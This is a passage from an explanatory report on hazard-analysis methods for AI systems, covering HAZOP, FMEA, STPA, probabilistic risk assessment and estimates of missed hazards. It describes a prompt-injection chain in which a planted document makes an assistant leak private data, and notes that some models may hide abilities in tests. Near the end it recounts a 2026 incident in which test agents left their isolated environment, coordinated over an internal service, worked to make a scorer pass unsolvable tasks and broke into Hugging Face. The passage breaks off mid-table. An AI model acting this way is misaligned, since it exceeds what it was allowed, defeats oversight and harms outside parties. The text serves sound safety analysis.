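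A company that uses a model for one definite purpose can look for the effects of an unknown ability instead of the ability itself. In the office, a program could compare each draft with the records and text that the assistant has read, and flag any private address that appears in neither. A flagged address would show that the assistant was getting addresses from somewhere else, even if nobody had thought of photographs. The check would work only for the kinds of information the company had decided to protect.

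A company could also restrict every new model from the start, without waiting to detect a mismatch, and lift the restrictions as tests succeed. For example, after an update, the assistant might draft replies for a month but not send them. An update is much easier to notice than a new ability, provided the supplier announces it. But if no photograph that would reveal the ability arrived in the mail that month, the company would let the assistant send messages again without knowing about the ability.

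## Searching by capability, knowledge and access

To match its safeguards to a model's abilities, a company needs a way to look for abilities that nobody has noticed. HAZOP, FMEA and STPA all begin with something the company can write down about its own system, such as functions, components or unacceptable outcomes. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) instead begins with a general list of what AI systems can do, what they know and what they can access. For each entry, assessors ask what harm it could lead to in the system they are studying.

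The framework extends probabilistic risk assessment, which normally requires people to specify in advance how a system can fail. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can identify every way an AI system might cause harm, so assessors sample the possibilities, using the list to help spread the sample widely. They also prefer a rough answer about many kinds of harm to a precise answer about a few.

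### Four kinds of aspect

They call each entry on the list an aspect and sort the aspects into four categories. The numbers below come from counting the entries in their published table.

| Category | What it covers | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Just over 30 | Inductive reasoning, autonomy, use of software tools |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | 5 | Software and AI engineering, social sciences |
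| Affordances | Inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act | 6 | Access control, speed and scale |
| Impact domains | Where the harm falls | 18 | An individual's privacy and security, ecosystem processes |

The taxonomy has five nested levels, from broadest to narrowest: categories, groups, aspects, clusters of related hazards, and individual hazards. For example, an assessor might add AI-written phishing emails aimed at one person to a cluster on psychology and cognitive science. A hazard here is usually an event close to the AI system, such as the bypassing of a security control. This is nearer to STPA's definition of a hazard than to the one in the general standards.

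Wisakanto and colleagues aim for full coverage only at the top three levels. The hazards in the bottom two are examples, and assessors must add the ones that apply to their own system. They can draw on catalogues of cyberattack techniques, collections of past incidents, outside experts, and suggestions from a language model that people then check. The categories overlap on purpose, so that assessors who miss a hazard under one heading may find it under another.

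### Pushing one aspect to its limit

For each aspect, the assessors imagine that it has reached the highest level it plausibly could while everything else about the system stays fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. It covers abilities the system might have, whereas a test result shows only what the system did in that test.

Their workbook, a spreadsheet that guides the assessment, includes nine-step scales to help with this. The scale for how well a system models the world begins with no meaningful ability, and at its third step the system accurately predicts the direct consequences of its own outputs. An assessor can compare a model with steps like these, but the upper steps are less useful, since the eighth refers to "transcendent or alternate planes of existence".

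The assessors also ask separately about harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wants, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something people want. For reasoning capabilities, one example of harm from competence is a system that combines knowledge from several fields into a new kind of scam, which criminals use a handful of times to steal about $20 million. An example of harm from incompetence is a system that misunderstands cause and effect and makes disastrous decisions while running a financial market or a nuclear power plant. The two can combine, as when a system plans very well but understands side effects poorly, and so skilfully carries out an unsafe plan.

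Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, and they consider it harder to assess because standard measures such as accuracy mostly detect failure. In the office, an FMEA of the attachment reader found only ways it could read badly. An assessor using this framework would also have to consider what could go wrong if the assistant reads attachments extremely well.

### Tracing harm in both directions

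The assessors then turn each possibility into a chain of steps from an aspect of the system to a harm. In one example, an assistant can add outside documents to the collection it consults. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant stores it. Later, while answering an ordinary question, the assistant retrieves the document, follows its instructions and forwards private data to someone who has no right to see it.

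That chain runs forward from the system, but assessors also work backward from an impact domain. For example, they might ask what the mass manipulation of a society would require. They might conclude that it requires detailed modelling of human psychology, which in turn requires strong reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. The backward search can reveal routes that the forward search missed.

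Harm can also grow along the way. The workbook lists 26 mechanisms, including accumulation, where small harms add up over time, and correlation, where a harm emerges because many users or copies of a system act alike. These matter most for a model developer, whose customers may all run into the same weakness.

### Bands and the report card

Precise probabilities would be misleading for events that have never happened, so the assessors assign each scenario a severity band and a likelihood band. Each severity band represents much greater harm than the one below it.

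| Severity level | Deaths, at least | One of the reference examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

Financial damage, job losses and environmental harm have their own thresholds. At the lower levels, one death counts the same as $10 million of damage.

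Eight of the nine likelihood bands each cover a factor of ten, and together they run from certainty down to 1 in 100 million. The ninth is for events that are impossible or rarer than one in a trillion. No band covers likelihoods around one in a billion, which is the kind of figure aviation engineers use for catastrophic failures.

To estimate the likelihood of a whole scenario, the assessors estimate its steps and combine them. Suppose they think there is an even chance that the office assistant can work out home addresses. If it can, they put the chance that a violent person gets an address this way within a year at 1 in 20, and the chance that he then kills somebody at 1 in 10. The probability of a death is

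$$0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.0025,$$

or 1 in 400. That falls in the band between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The workbook's table combines this with the lowest severity level to give a risk level of 3 on a scale from 0 to 9. Even if the death were almost certain, the level would be only 4. The scale leaves room for catastrophes, so a single killing comes out near the bottom.

The calculation also depends on its first factor, the probability that the ability exists. An assessor who has never thought of the ability has no reason to estimate that probability, so the scenario doesn't enter the workbook.

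The workbook then produces a report card showing the highest risk level in each group of aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues use the highest level so that milder scenarios can't dilute a severe one. The card therefore shows the same level for ten scenarios at level 5 as for one, though a separate table counts the scenarios in each pair of bands. Omitting a scenario changes the card only if that scenario would have raised the highest level in its group, so the card can look the same after a poor search as after a good one.

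The card also sorts the scenarios by the part of society they damage: its social fabric, economy, critical infrastructure, government, environment or public health. The killing of one customer doesn't fit well into any of these categories. Whoever commissions the assessment can define others, and the office company would need to do so.

### Three thousand triples

Serious hazards often need several aspects at once. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system, which together could let an AI plan an attack that would be impossible without any one of them. Suppose, as a simplification, that a taxonomy lists 20 capabilities, 15 areas of knowledge and 10 affordances. Taking one of each gives

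$$20 \times 15 \times 10 = 3{,}000$$

triples. At the three minutes allowed for a HAZOP prompt, they would take 150 hours. That is a lot of meetings, but it isn't hopeless, since the invented HAZOP of a plant with 60 nodes took 105.

The number of combinations grows quickly with small changes, however. If the assessors also ask about 12 impact domains for each triple, they have 36,000 combinations to consider, which would take 1,800 hours. Splitting each area of knowledge into ten narrower ones raises the 3,000 triples to 30,000. Three minutes is also too short for many triples. "More flow" in a pipe is one deviation, whereas a triple such as reasoning, social sciences and internet access could lead to hundreds of scenarios.

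Pairs are easier. The same three lists give

$$20 \times 15 + 20 \times 10 + 15 \times 10 = 650$$

pairs of entries from different lists, or about 33 hours at three minutes each. Wisakanto and colleagues accordingly provide a matrix for going through pairs, which assessors use in some of the workbook's more thorough settings. For triples and larger combinations, they suggest starting from known threats and ones the assessors can imagine.

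The assessors decide for themselves when they have sampled an aspect enough, whereas a HAZOP team has a worksheet to fill. The assessors write down their reasons before moving to the next aspect. A reviewer can challenge these reasons but, as with a SWIFT log, has no grid to check them against.

### Looking for the home address

Suppose the list of 20 capabilities includes "inference from documents", the 15 areas of knowledge include "location data", and the 10 affordances include "company mailbox". The home address hazard is then one of 3,000 triples. If the assessors picked 150 triples at random, they would have a 5% chance of picking that one, and about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the ten that combine inference from documents with location data.

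Going through the pairs would be much more reliable. "Inference from documents" would certainly be paired with "location data", and a reviewer could then easily see that the model might work out where a customer lives.

But those two entries are on the lists only because of hindsight. The published taxonomy includes neither at the level of aspects. Its closest capabilities are inductive reasoning and "multimodal engagement", which covers handling pictures as well as text. None of its five areas of knowledge is specifically about places, although a lower level could include geography. Its impact domains do include an individual's privacy and security.

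The nearest pair in the real taxonomy would be multimodal engagement and individual privacy, so the assessors would ask how a system that understands pictures could harm somebody's privacy. They would probably think first of faces, then of papers on a desk in the background, and they would have a fair chance of thinking about where the picture was taken. This seems a better prompt than any of the 420 in the office HAZOP because it doesn't depend on a correct description of the assistant's functions. Imagining the ability at its highest plausible level also helps, since the assessors then don't have to believe that the model already has it.

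However, two features of the procedure work against them. In the setting that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for ordinary use, the assessors consider individual aspects but make their estimates for whole groups. The corresponding pair of groups, "richness of engagement" and "individual", suggests very little. The assessors also choose which pathways to analyse based on their first impression of how severe the harm could be. With limited time, they would reasonably put a possible attack on a power grid ahead of one customer's address.

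The model's developer might rank the hazard higher. If a million offices used the same model, accumulation could raise the expected harm from one death to dozens, the next severity level. The framework suits the developer better than the office company because its purpose is to find risks to society.

### Fishbone diagrams and risk taxonomies

Companies had simpler aids before this framework. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) drew on an international standard on risk assessment techniques and practice in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 techniques and selected ten that they thought could help AI companies with catastrophic risks. Two of the three for identifying risks, the fishbone diagram and the risk taxonomy, resemble parts of the newer framework.

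A fishbone diagram works backward from one undesired event. The team writes the event at the head of the fish and draws categories of causes as bones, often including people, equipment, methods and environment. For each category, it keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In an example from aviation, the event is a failed tyre. Under equipment, the team finds that the tyres were mismatched because an old one had been replaced with a newer version.

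In the office's fishbone diagram, the head could be "a former partner learns a customer's new address from the company". The team might write under "people" that an employee approved a draft without reading it, and under "methods" that the phone log doesn't update the contact list. Under "equipment", it would probably look for ways the assistant could malfunction, and might stop there. Koessler and Schuett warn that a team that leaves out an important category also misses the causes in it. They suggest taking categories from a taxonomy, so the office team could use capabilities, knowledge and affordances. Under "capabilities", it would then have to consider what the assistant might do well enough to reveal an address.

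The diagram is quick and simple, but it shows causes leading only toward the head. Koessler and Schuett therefore consider it unsuitable for risks with feedback loops, such as competition between companies. They add that asking "why?" may reveal little about questions people have long thought about.

A risk taxonomy sorts known risks into categories, and gaps between the categories can suggest new risks. Researchers at Google DeepMind made a grid that crossed the technical reasons an AI system might pursue the wrong goals with the ways this could lead to catastrophe. They had no published scenario for two of the six cells. Koessler and Schuett show how a team can fill such gaps using an existing classification of global catastrophes, which mentioned AI only as a weapon. They combined its entries on food supplies and cognitive biases to arrive at a scenario in which the food system collapses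 because people trust AI too much.

They think any taxonomy will most likely miss some risks, so they advise companies to keep at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risks and to review them regularly, for example every three or six months. A taxonomy can also make a search look more complete than it is. Its designers usually aim for categories that cover every possible case, and a reader who finds something in every category may assume that the contents are complete as well. Nearly any catastrophe can be classified under accidents, misuse or structural causes, but those categories don't help anyone think of a particular one.

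Larger collections, too, could alert the office team only to an ability that somebody had already described. The AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists many potential and observed risks, but Jackson and colleagues point out that many of its entries overlap, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much it covers.

### Missing entries and missing evidence

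A capability missing from the taxonomy gets no bottleneck analysis and doesn't appear in any pair or triple. Broad headings make omissions less likely, since almost any mental ability fits under "reasoning", but the broader the heading, the less it helps an assessor think of specific capabilities. The ability to infer addresses falls under "inductive reasoning", yet an assessor who reads that heading may never think of it. A narrow heading such as "inference from documents" would bring it to mind, but there are so many possible narrow headings that any list will omit most of them.

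The backward search gives some protection because an assessor who starts from individual privacy can find a missing capability by asking how someone's address could leak, much as an STPA team starts from a loss. This helps only if the assessor traces the causes far enough, and the impact domains could also have gaps.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't completely address unknown unknowns, and that assessors may fixate on the categories and examples they are given. The workbook contains many examples, so fixation could be a serious problem.

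The evidence for the framework so far is expert opinion. Specialists in high-consequence risks and in established risk assessment reviewed drafts and commented on whether the steps were clear and the estimates consistent. They particularly liked the breakdown of scenarios and the search in both directions, and asked for calibration exercises for assessors before they begin. This kind of review can improve a procedure, but it doesn't show how many hazards the procedure finds. In 2025, the workbook was an early test version, and the larger planned case studies had not yet been done.

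In their own comparison, Wisakanto and colleagues rate probabilistic risk assessment high for covering the ways AI could threaten society and low for enforcing objectivity. The low rating is candid, but it weakens the high one because the framework's designers assigned both. Jackson and colleagues (2026) describe the framework with the same four categories and call it robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is a co-author. They also write in the same work that current risk frameworks can't handle the number of variables and interactions in AI risks.

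A direct test would not be very hard to design. Two similar groups of assessors could list the hazards of the same AI system, one with the taxonomy and one without it, and the researchers could compare both lists with the problems that users and testers later found. The workbook would help because it records every scenario in a standard form, and Wisakanto and colleagues hope it will support such studies. The later problems would need to come from people who hadn't used the taxonomy, or the comparison would favour whatever the taxonomy already contained.

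## How many hazards a study misses, and how to estimate the number

Potts and colleagues have already run a similar test on a service without AI. They compared SWIFT with the health-care version of FMEA at the blood-thinner clinic, using a separate team for each method. The teams had members with matching jobs, the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks. Two of the researchers then compared the teams' lists of hazards entry by entry.

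| | SWIFT team's list | FMEA team's list |
|---|---|---|
| Risks on the list | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other team's list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other team's list | 11 | 14 |
| Missing from the other team's list | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of matches differ because one entry on a team's list sometimes covered two on the other's. More than half of each list was missing from the other altogether. The FMEA team gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further work. The SWIFT team fully identified none of these and partly identified five. The seven it missed included writing down the wrong dose and failing to make sure the patient understands a new dose.

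Both teams also missed problems that the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, for example because of poor communication with family doctors. These risks hardly appeared on either list, because the diagram showed only tasks under the clinic's direct control. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples. The FMEA team brought up how well patients understand their treatment, but left it out of the results because it didn't fit the procedure.

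Nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards, so a team's confidence is a poor guide to the share of the real hazards it has found.

Only one team used each method, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the methods and how much from the people. But in the earlier study, where two groups applied FMEA to the same process, the groups mapped the process in much the same way and still listed only a few of the same risks. So the people probably account for a good part of the difference, although a structured method is supposed to make differences between people matter less.

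### STPA against the older methods

*STPA Primer*, an introduction by the method's proponents, claims, as Leveson and Thomas do, that the causes STPA identifies are "a superset" of those identified by other techniques. The claim is at least easy to test, because a single cause that another method found and STPA missed would refute it.

Kim summarises two cases in slides on using STPA for subsea equipment. In the first, Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything in the fault-tree analysis, plus additional hazards. Leveson and Thomas co-wrote that comparison. In the second, two people spent three months applying STPA to a US missile defence system that had already gone through the standard analyses. They found so many flaws that the programme delayed deployment by six months to fix them.

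The missile case was a second analysis of an existing system, and a second analysis nearly always finds something new. Potts and colleagues found that the FMEA team identified 42 risks missing from the SWIFT list, and that the SWIFT team identified 33 missing from the FMEA list. If they had reported only the first number, FMEA would have seemed clearly better. To show that STPA is better than a HAZOP, somebody would also have to run a HAZOP on a design already analysed with STPA, or give both teams the same design and the same number of hours.

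The same problem affects *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021), which describes a study at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Thomas taught STPA to 59 NRC staff in seminars and workshops, and they found real flaws that teams using older methods had overlooked in digital control designs. Thomas is an advocate of the method, and the participants were whoever was free to attend. But they ranged from summer hires to people with more than 20 years of experience, so the method doesn't seem to work only for experts.

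The staff were more cautious than Thomas in the part of the report they wrote. They were concerned about licence applications that rest largely on the claim that STPA, or a similar method, has found all significant hazards. The quality of such an analysis depends on the competence of the analysts, which the staff had no criteria for judging. They wanted to use the method on a real project before evaluating anyone else's analysis. They would have had similar reasons to doubt such a claim about any other method. NRC staff had separately examined six versions of FMEA for software and found no sound technical basis for requiring any of them.

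More independent evidence comes from *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the Finnish research institute VTT. It compared STPA with fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, and found that for some systems STPA revealed faults that the others missed.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, used a better design. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on STPA, describes a blind study of a system that injects coolant into a reactor at high pressure. The study tested which of several methods could identify an accident. This avoids the problem of the second look, because the study checks every method against the same actual event instead of another team's list. Leveson and Thomas write that in some comparisons only STPA found an accident that the analysts hadn't been told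 about.

But a comparison based on one accident tests the methods on only one hazard, and the result depends heavily on which accident is chosen. An accident in which every component worked as designed favours STPA, whereas one caused by a cracked valve would favour FMEA. EPRI concluded from its own research on digital controls that no single method can deal with all their hazards. Sandia National Laboratories responded with a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees, which would make little sense if STPA already found everything that fault trees find.

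### Checking a study against later accidents

The share of a plant's later accidents that appear in its HAZOP records understates the share of hazards the study found, because the company will have done something about the hazards it knew of.

Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, all equally likely to cause an accident, and a HAZOP finds 80 of them. The company then makes each of those 80 ten times less likely to cause an accident. For every 20 accidents caused by the missed hazards, about 8 are caused by the recorded ones. The HAZOP therefore missed the cause of 20 out of 28 accidents, or 71%, though it missed only 20% of the hazards. Someone who looked only at the accidents might think it was a bad study.

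An accident can also come from a hazard that was recorded but underestimated. NASA groups these risks with those nobody knows about as "unknown and underappreciated" risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Foam had struck shuttles many times before it fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. A count of missed hazards would include neither accident. The check therefore needs one count of accidents from hazards the study never recorded and another of accidents from hazards it recorded but underestimated.

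### Estimating the total from the overlap

When there are few accidents, the overlap between the two teams' lists can be used to estimate how many hazards both missed. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a later catch carry marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

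Suppose that one team finds 30 hazards, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 24 hazards, which suggests that it finds about half of all hazards. Its 30 hazards would then be half the total:

$$\hat N = \frac{30 \times 24}{12} = 60.$$

Together the teams found $30+24-12=42$ different hazards, so they missed about 18. The estimated total of about 60 is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 90 if the teams had 8 hazards in common, and 45 if they had 16.

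Potts and colleagues applied this method to the clinic, with a standard correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman for small numbers. They counted each partial match as half a match. The overlap is then about 23 risks, and the estimate is

$$\frac{(61+1)(72+1)}{23+1} - 1 \approx 190.$$

The two workshops together found roughly 110 different risks, so on this estimate they missed about 80. The SWIFT team alone found about a third of the total.

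The result depends on what counts as the same risk. The two researchers first matched the lists independently, with only moderate agreement, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The same formula gives these results under other rules for partial matches.

| Rule for partial matches | Estimated total | Share the two teams found together |
|---|---|---|
| Count as full matches | 150 | 69% |
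| Count as half | 190 | 58% |
| Don't count | 258 | 45% |

Even under the most generous rule, eight hours of workshops missed almost a third of the risks. A longer FMEA might have found more, and nine of the ten participants said they needed more time.

### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The calculation works only if the second team is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the first team found it. With marked fish, this fails if some fish avoid every net. The marked fish are then mostly the ones that are easy to catch, so they are more likely to be caught again, and the biologists see a lot of marks and underestimate how many fish are in the lake.

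Hazards differ in the same way. Suppose a system has $N$ hazards and each of two teams finds hazard $i$ with probability $p_i$. Each team then expects to find $\sum_i p_i$ hazards and the two lists to share $\sum_i p_i^2$. The estimate is roughly

$$\hat N \approx \frac{\left(\sum_i p_i\right)^2}{\sum_i p_i^2} \le N,$$

which equals the true number only if every hazard is equally easy to find.

The error can be large. Suppose a system has 40 obvious hazards, which each team finds with probability 0.8, and 60 obscure ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. Each team finds about 38 hazards, 32 obvious and 6 obscure. About 26 hazards appear on both lists, nearly all of them obvious, so the estimated total is 55. The two lists contain about 50 different hazards between them, so the teams would conclude that they had found 90% of the total when they had found half.

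A hazard that neither team has any chance of finding doesn't affect the estimate. In the clinic, needle injuries appear on neither list, so the 190 is best understood as an estimate of the risks that fitted on the shared diagram. In the office, if neither team suspects that the assistant can work out an address from a photograph, the two lists may still agree closely, and the estimate will then be reassuringly close to the number of hazards they found, even though both missed this one.

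Teams with different strengths produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If engineers find the software faults and employees find the hazards from awkward customers, their lists overlap little even when together they cover almost everything. This may have happened in the clinic, where both the methods and the people differed. The estimate is therefore not a strict lower limit, but teams from the same company, using the same description of the system, are more likely to share blind spots than to complement each other perfectly.

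When similar teams' lists overlap little, at least one list is therefore missing a lot. Potts and colleagues similarly say that if two methods that both aim to be comprehensive give very different results, at least one isn't valid. Strong agreement is much weaker evidence that the lists are complete, since it could come from thorough work or from both teams missing the same hazards.

### The chance that the next finding is new

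The other estimator suits a stream of findings, such as reports from testers or users, and doesn't need two teams. Alan Turing devised it for codebreaking during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose testers have reported 200 findings. Many describe the same few hazards, but 30 of them describe a hazard that nobody else has reported. The chance that the next finding reveals a new hazard is then about

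$$\frac{30}{200} = 15\%.$$

One of the 200 reports would contain a hazard new to someone who had read the other 199 only if that hazard appears in no other report, which is true of 30 of them. The next report is in much the same position, so the chance that it contains a new hazard is about 30 in 200.

The 15% is a share of reports, so it doesn't show how many hazards remain. There could be five that each account for 3% of all reports, or 1,500 that each account for 0.01%. The company could expect to know about all five fairly soon, but finding the 1,500 would take years.

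The way people report also affects the figure. If colleagues rush to reproduce a weakness that one tester found, the repeats make the chance of a new finding look smaller than it is. If the company pays only for the first report of each problem, nobody sends in repeats, and almost every finding looks new. The figure also applies only if the next report comes from the same kind of search. A hundred engineers who all test for wrong recipients might reach a figure of 1%, but somebody from the women's shelter would still quickly find a new hazard.

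### Neither number weighs severity

Both calculations count a late reply and a fatal disclosure as one hazard each. The 18 missed hazards in the first example could all be trivial, or one of them could be worse than all 42 listed hazards combined.

A small share of the hazards on a list often accounts for most of the risk. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of hazard analysis around surgery, describes a SWIFT study that found 102 risks. Its top 20 recommendations covered an estimated 75% of the total risk. That total excludes any risk from hazards the group missed. But if risk is that concentrated, a study could find nine-tenths of the hazards and still miss most of the harm.

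A company can repeat the calculations for severe hazards alone, though the numbers will be much smaller. If 12 of the 200 findings are severe and 9 of those describe a hazard reported only once, the chance that the next severe finding is new is about 75%, compared with 15% for all findings. In the clinic, the SWIFT team matched about 32% of the FMEA team's whole list but, counting partial matches as half, only about 21% of its 12 worst risks. With only 12 risks, this difference could easily be chance. The comparison also depends on one team's severity ratings, and nobody can rate a hazard that is on neither list.

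### Language models as analysts

A language model can keep suggesting hazards for hours, so it might widen a search with little effort. Diemert and Weber (2023) reported an early trial in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* They described a simple water heater to ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3 at the time, and asked it 78 questions based on STPA's types of unsafe control action. A typical question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could make the outgoing water hotter than 90 degrees.

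Of the 78 answers, 64% contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something wrong. Quality fell as the heater became more complicated, with incorrect statements making up about 11% of the words for the simplest version and about 36% for the most complex. The researchers graded the answers themselves. Models have improved so much since then that the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

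Diemert and Weber gave ChatGPT a definition of the dangerous event and added the sentence "There are no more dangerous events". In preliminary runs without that sentence, ChatGPT had brought up other dangers, such as the water in the tank freezing. The added sentence made the answers easier to grade, but it also suppressed the answers that matter most to a team looking for hazards it hasn't listed.

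Diemert and Weber suggest that even a wrong answer may help, because it can expose an assumption that the analysts never wrote down, but wrong answers still take time to read. In the 2026 test of automated HAZOP described earlier, only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. At three minutes per scenario, a team that reads 200 of them takes 10 hours to find between 38 and 74 valid ones, and it may already have thought of most of those.

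Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues use a program to keep the model thorough in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026). The program creates an empty slot for each of the four kinds of unsafe action, for every control action of every controller, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a question, as a tired team might. But the model also draws the control structure that the program uses to create the slots, so an action missing from the structure gets no slot. The office's spreadsheet formulas could be missed in this way.

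Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to tools of this kind. They derived 29 principles for the tool, such as logging every call to the model and never inventing a safety standard, and tested whether models would arrive at the same principles by analysing the tool's design. A pair of strong models recovered 26 of the 29, and a weaker pair recovered 15.

The score of 26 out of 29 measures agreement with a list the researchers already had, so a hazard missing from that list can't lower it. The program recognised each principle by its wording. The tool's design already includes measures such as the log, which may have made some of the principles easy to recover. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings, which is a good reason to distrust any single run.

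A capture-recapture estimate depends on how many entries two lists share, and that count depends on how the entries are matched. The first version of a tool for comparing the output of several models compared labels, and it reported total disagreement whenever two models gave the same controller different names. The next version compared the words in each entry. A further comparison by meaning found between 43 and 61 percentage points more overlap than the word-based one. If two models each list 50 hazards and the comparison by words finds 10 in common, the estimated total is 250. If the comparison by meaning finds 35, the estimate is about 71. Anyone who reports such an estimate for lists written by models should also report how they matched the entries.

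To test whether a model widens a team's search, researchers could let a team finish its list and then show it the model's. They would count the valid hazards that were new to the team and assess the serious ones separately. They would also need a second team that spent the same extra hours without the model, because any team will find more with more time. Later incidents, or an accident the team was not told about, as in EPRI's study, could show what both the team and the model had missed.

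### When the analyst resembles the system

If the office company uses a language model to look for hazards in an assistant that also runs on a language model, the two may share weaknesses. Most of the text about AI that the analyst model was trained on describes older models, so it may miss a new ability that it has itself, much as the assistant's developers did.

Using several models helps only to the extent that they differ. The strong pair that Tetteh and colleagues used consists of two Claude models, both from Anthropic. These models have probably learned from much of the same data, so their lists may overlap heavily, which would make a capture-recapture estimate too low. A model from a different company would be a better source for the second list, and a group of people with different jobs would probably be better still.

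An attack on the system can also mislead the analyst. Tetteh and colleagues include among their tool's hazards a tampered description that steers the analysis. In the office, a document with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak a record. If the same document were attached to the system's description, it could also make the analyst omit that leak from its list. A more speculative worry is that a model that hides some of its abilities in tests, as a few already seem to, could leave them out of a hazard study for the same reasons.

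A model can still be useful as an analyst despite these problems. Human analysts also share blind spots with the people who design plants, and HAZOP teams handle this by bringing in outsiders. A sensible approach is to treat the model as one member of the team. Preferably, the others would see its suggestions only after writing down their own, so that the team can count the hazards that both found.

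### Estimates for a system that keeps changing

These estimates work only if the system stays the same between the two studies. Two teams that visit a plant a month apart see the same pipes, but if the supplier updates the office assistant's model between the studies, the second team examines a different assistant. Suppose that 6 of the 24 hazards the second team finds come from the update. The estimate for the old hazards should then use only the other 18, which gives $30\times18/12=45$ instead of 60. The total number of hazards from the update remains unknown, because only one team had a chance to find them.

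The company should therefore have both teams work on the same version in the same week, and repeat the comparison after each major update. This takes little time. The two clinic workshops took about 40 hours of the participants' time in all, plus the facilitators' time. Studying only what has changed since the last version would be quicker, but a hazard that the first study missed could then stay missing through every later one. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar problem with risk estimates. When developers compare each model only with the one before it, the total risk can climb without anybody noticing.

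Checking against accidents is harder still. A chemical company can draw on decades of accident reports from similar plants, but AI systems have a short history and their uses change quickly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports. They may record the incidents that got the most public attention rather than the most likely or severe ones. Developers also often assess a model early, while many harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products. When a developer decides whether to release a model, it may therefore have little evidence of what its study missed.

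For the general-purpose model, the total number of hazards may not be meaningful, since it grows with every new use people find. The office company has a fixed set of uses, so it can reasonably ask what share of the hazards it has found. A developer would do better to track the share of findings that are new. If that share is 15% after 200 findings and still 15% after 800, the number of one-off findings has risen from 30 to 120, and there is no sign that testers are running out of hazards to find. A falling share would be more encouraging, but only for the kinds of hazard the testers have been looking for, and only until the next release.

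## Published AI hazard lists compared with the incidents of 2026

Another way to check a hazard study is to see whether its list included events that happened later. Two analyses of AI developers, one by Mylius and one by Carlucci and colleagues, had already been published by July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

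### What happened in July

According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI was measuring its models' skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents reached the internet on 8 July and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to the agents on 20 July.

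*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account by two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had received unsolvable tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to make the automatic scorer pass their work anyway. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but still joined.

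OpenAI writes that the agents' motive was to cheat by finding solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had set up no such check. Wijk and colleagues base their conclusion on the agents' recorded reasoning. This is good evidence, though they had to rely on AI tools to read much of it, and they describe those tools as often unreliable.

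There had been warnings. According to OpenAI, an agent left a request for other agents on the internal service on 12 May. By the end of May, agents had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a running test, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity took the service down. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

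Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have disclosed unauthorised actions by AI agents, as OpenAI has. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses the July attack alongside patterns of risk across the industry. The July case is still the best one for checking the lists because both OpenAI and outsiders have given detailed accounts of it.

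### What the lists had named

Mylius published *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* in 2025, and Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis in June 2026. The table shows the entries closest to the July events.

| Analysis | Entry | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mylius | An agent creates unauthorised communication channels | Agents messaged one another and connected to outside services | Good, though his example was only a hidden connection to an outside service |
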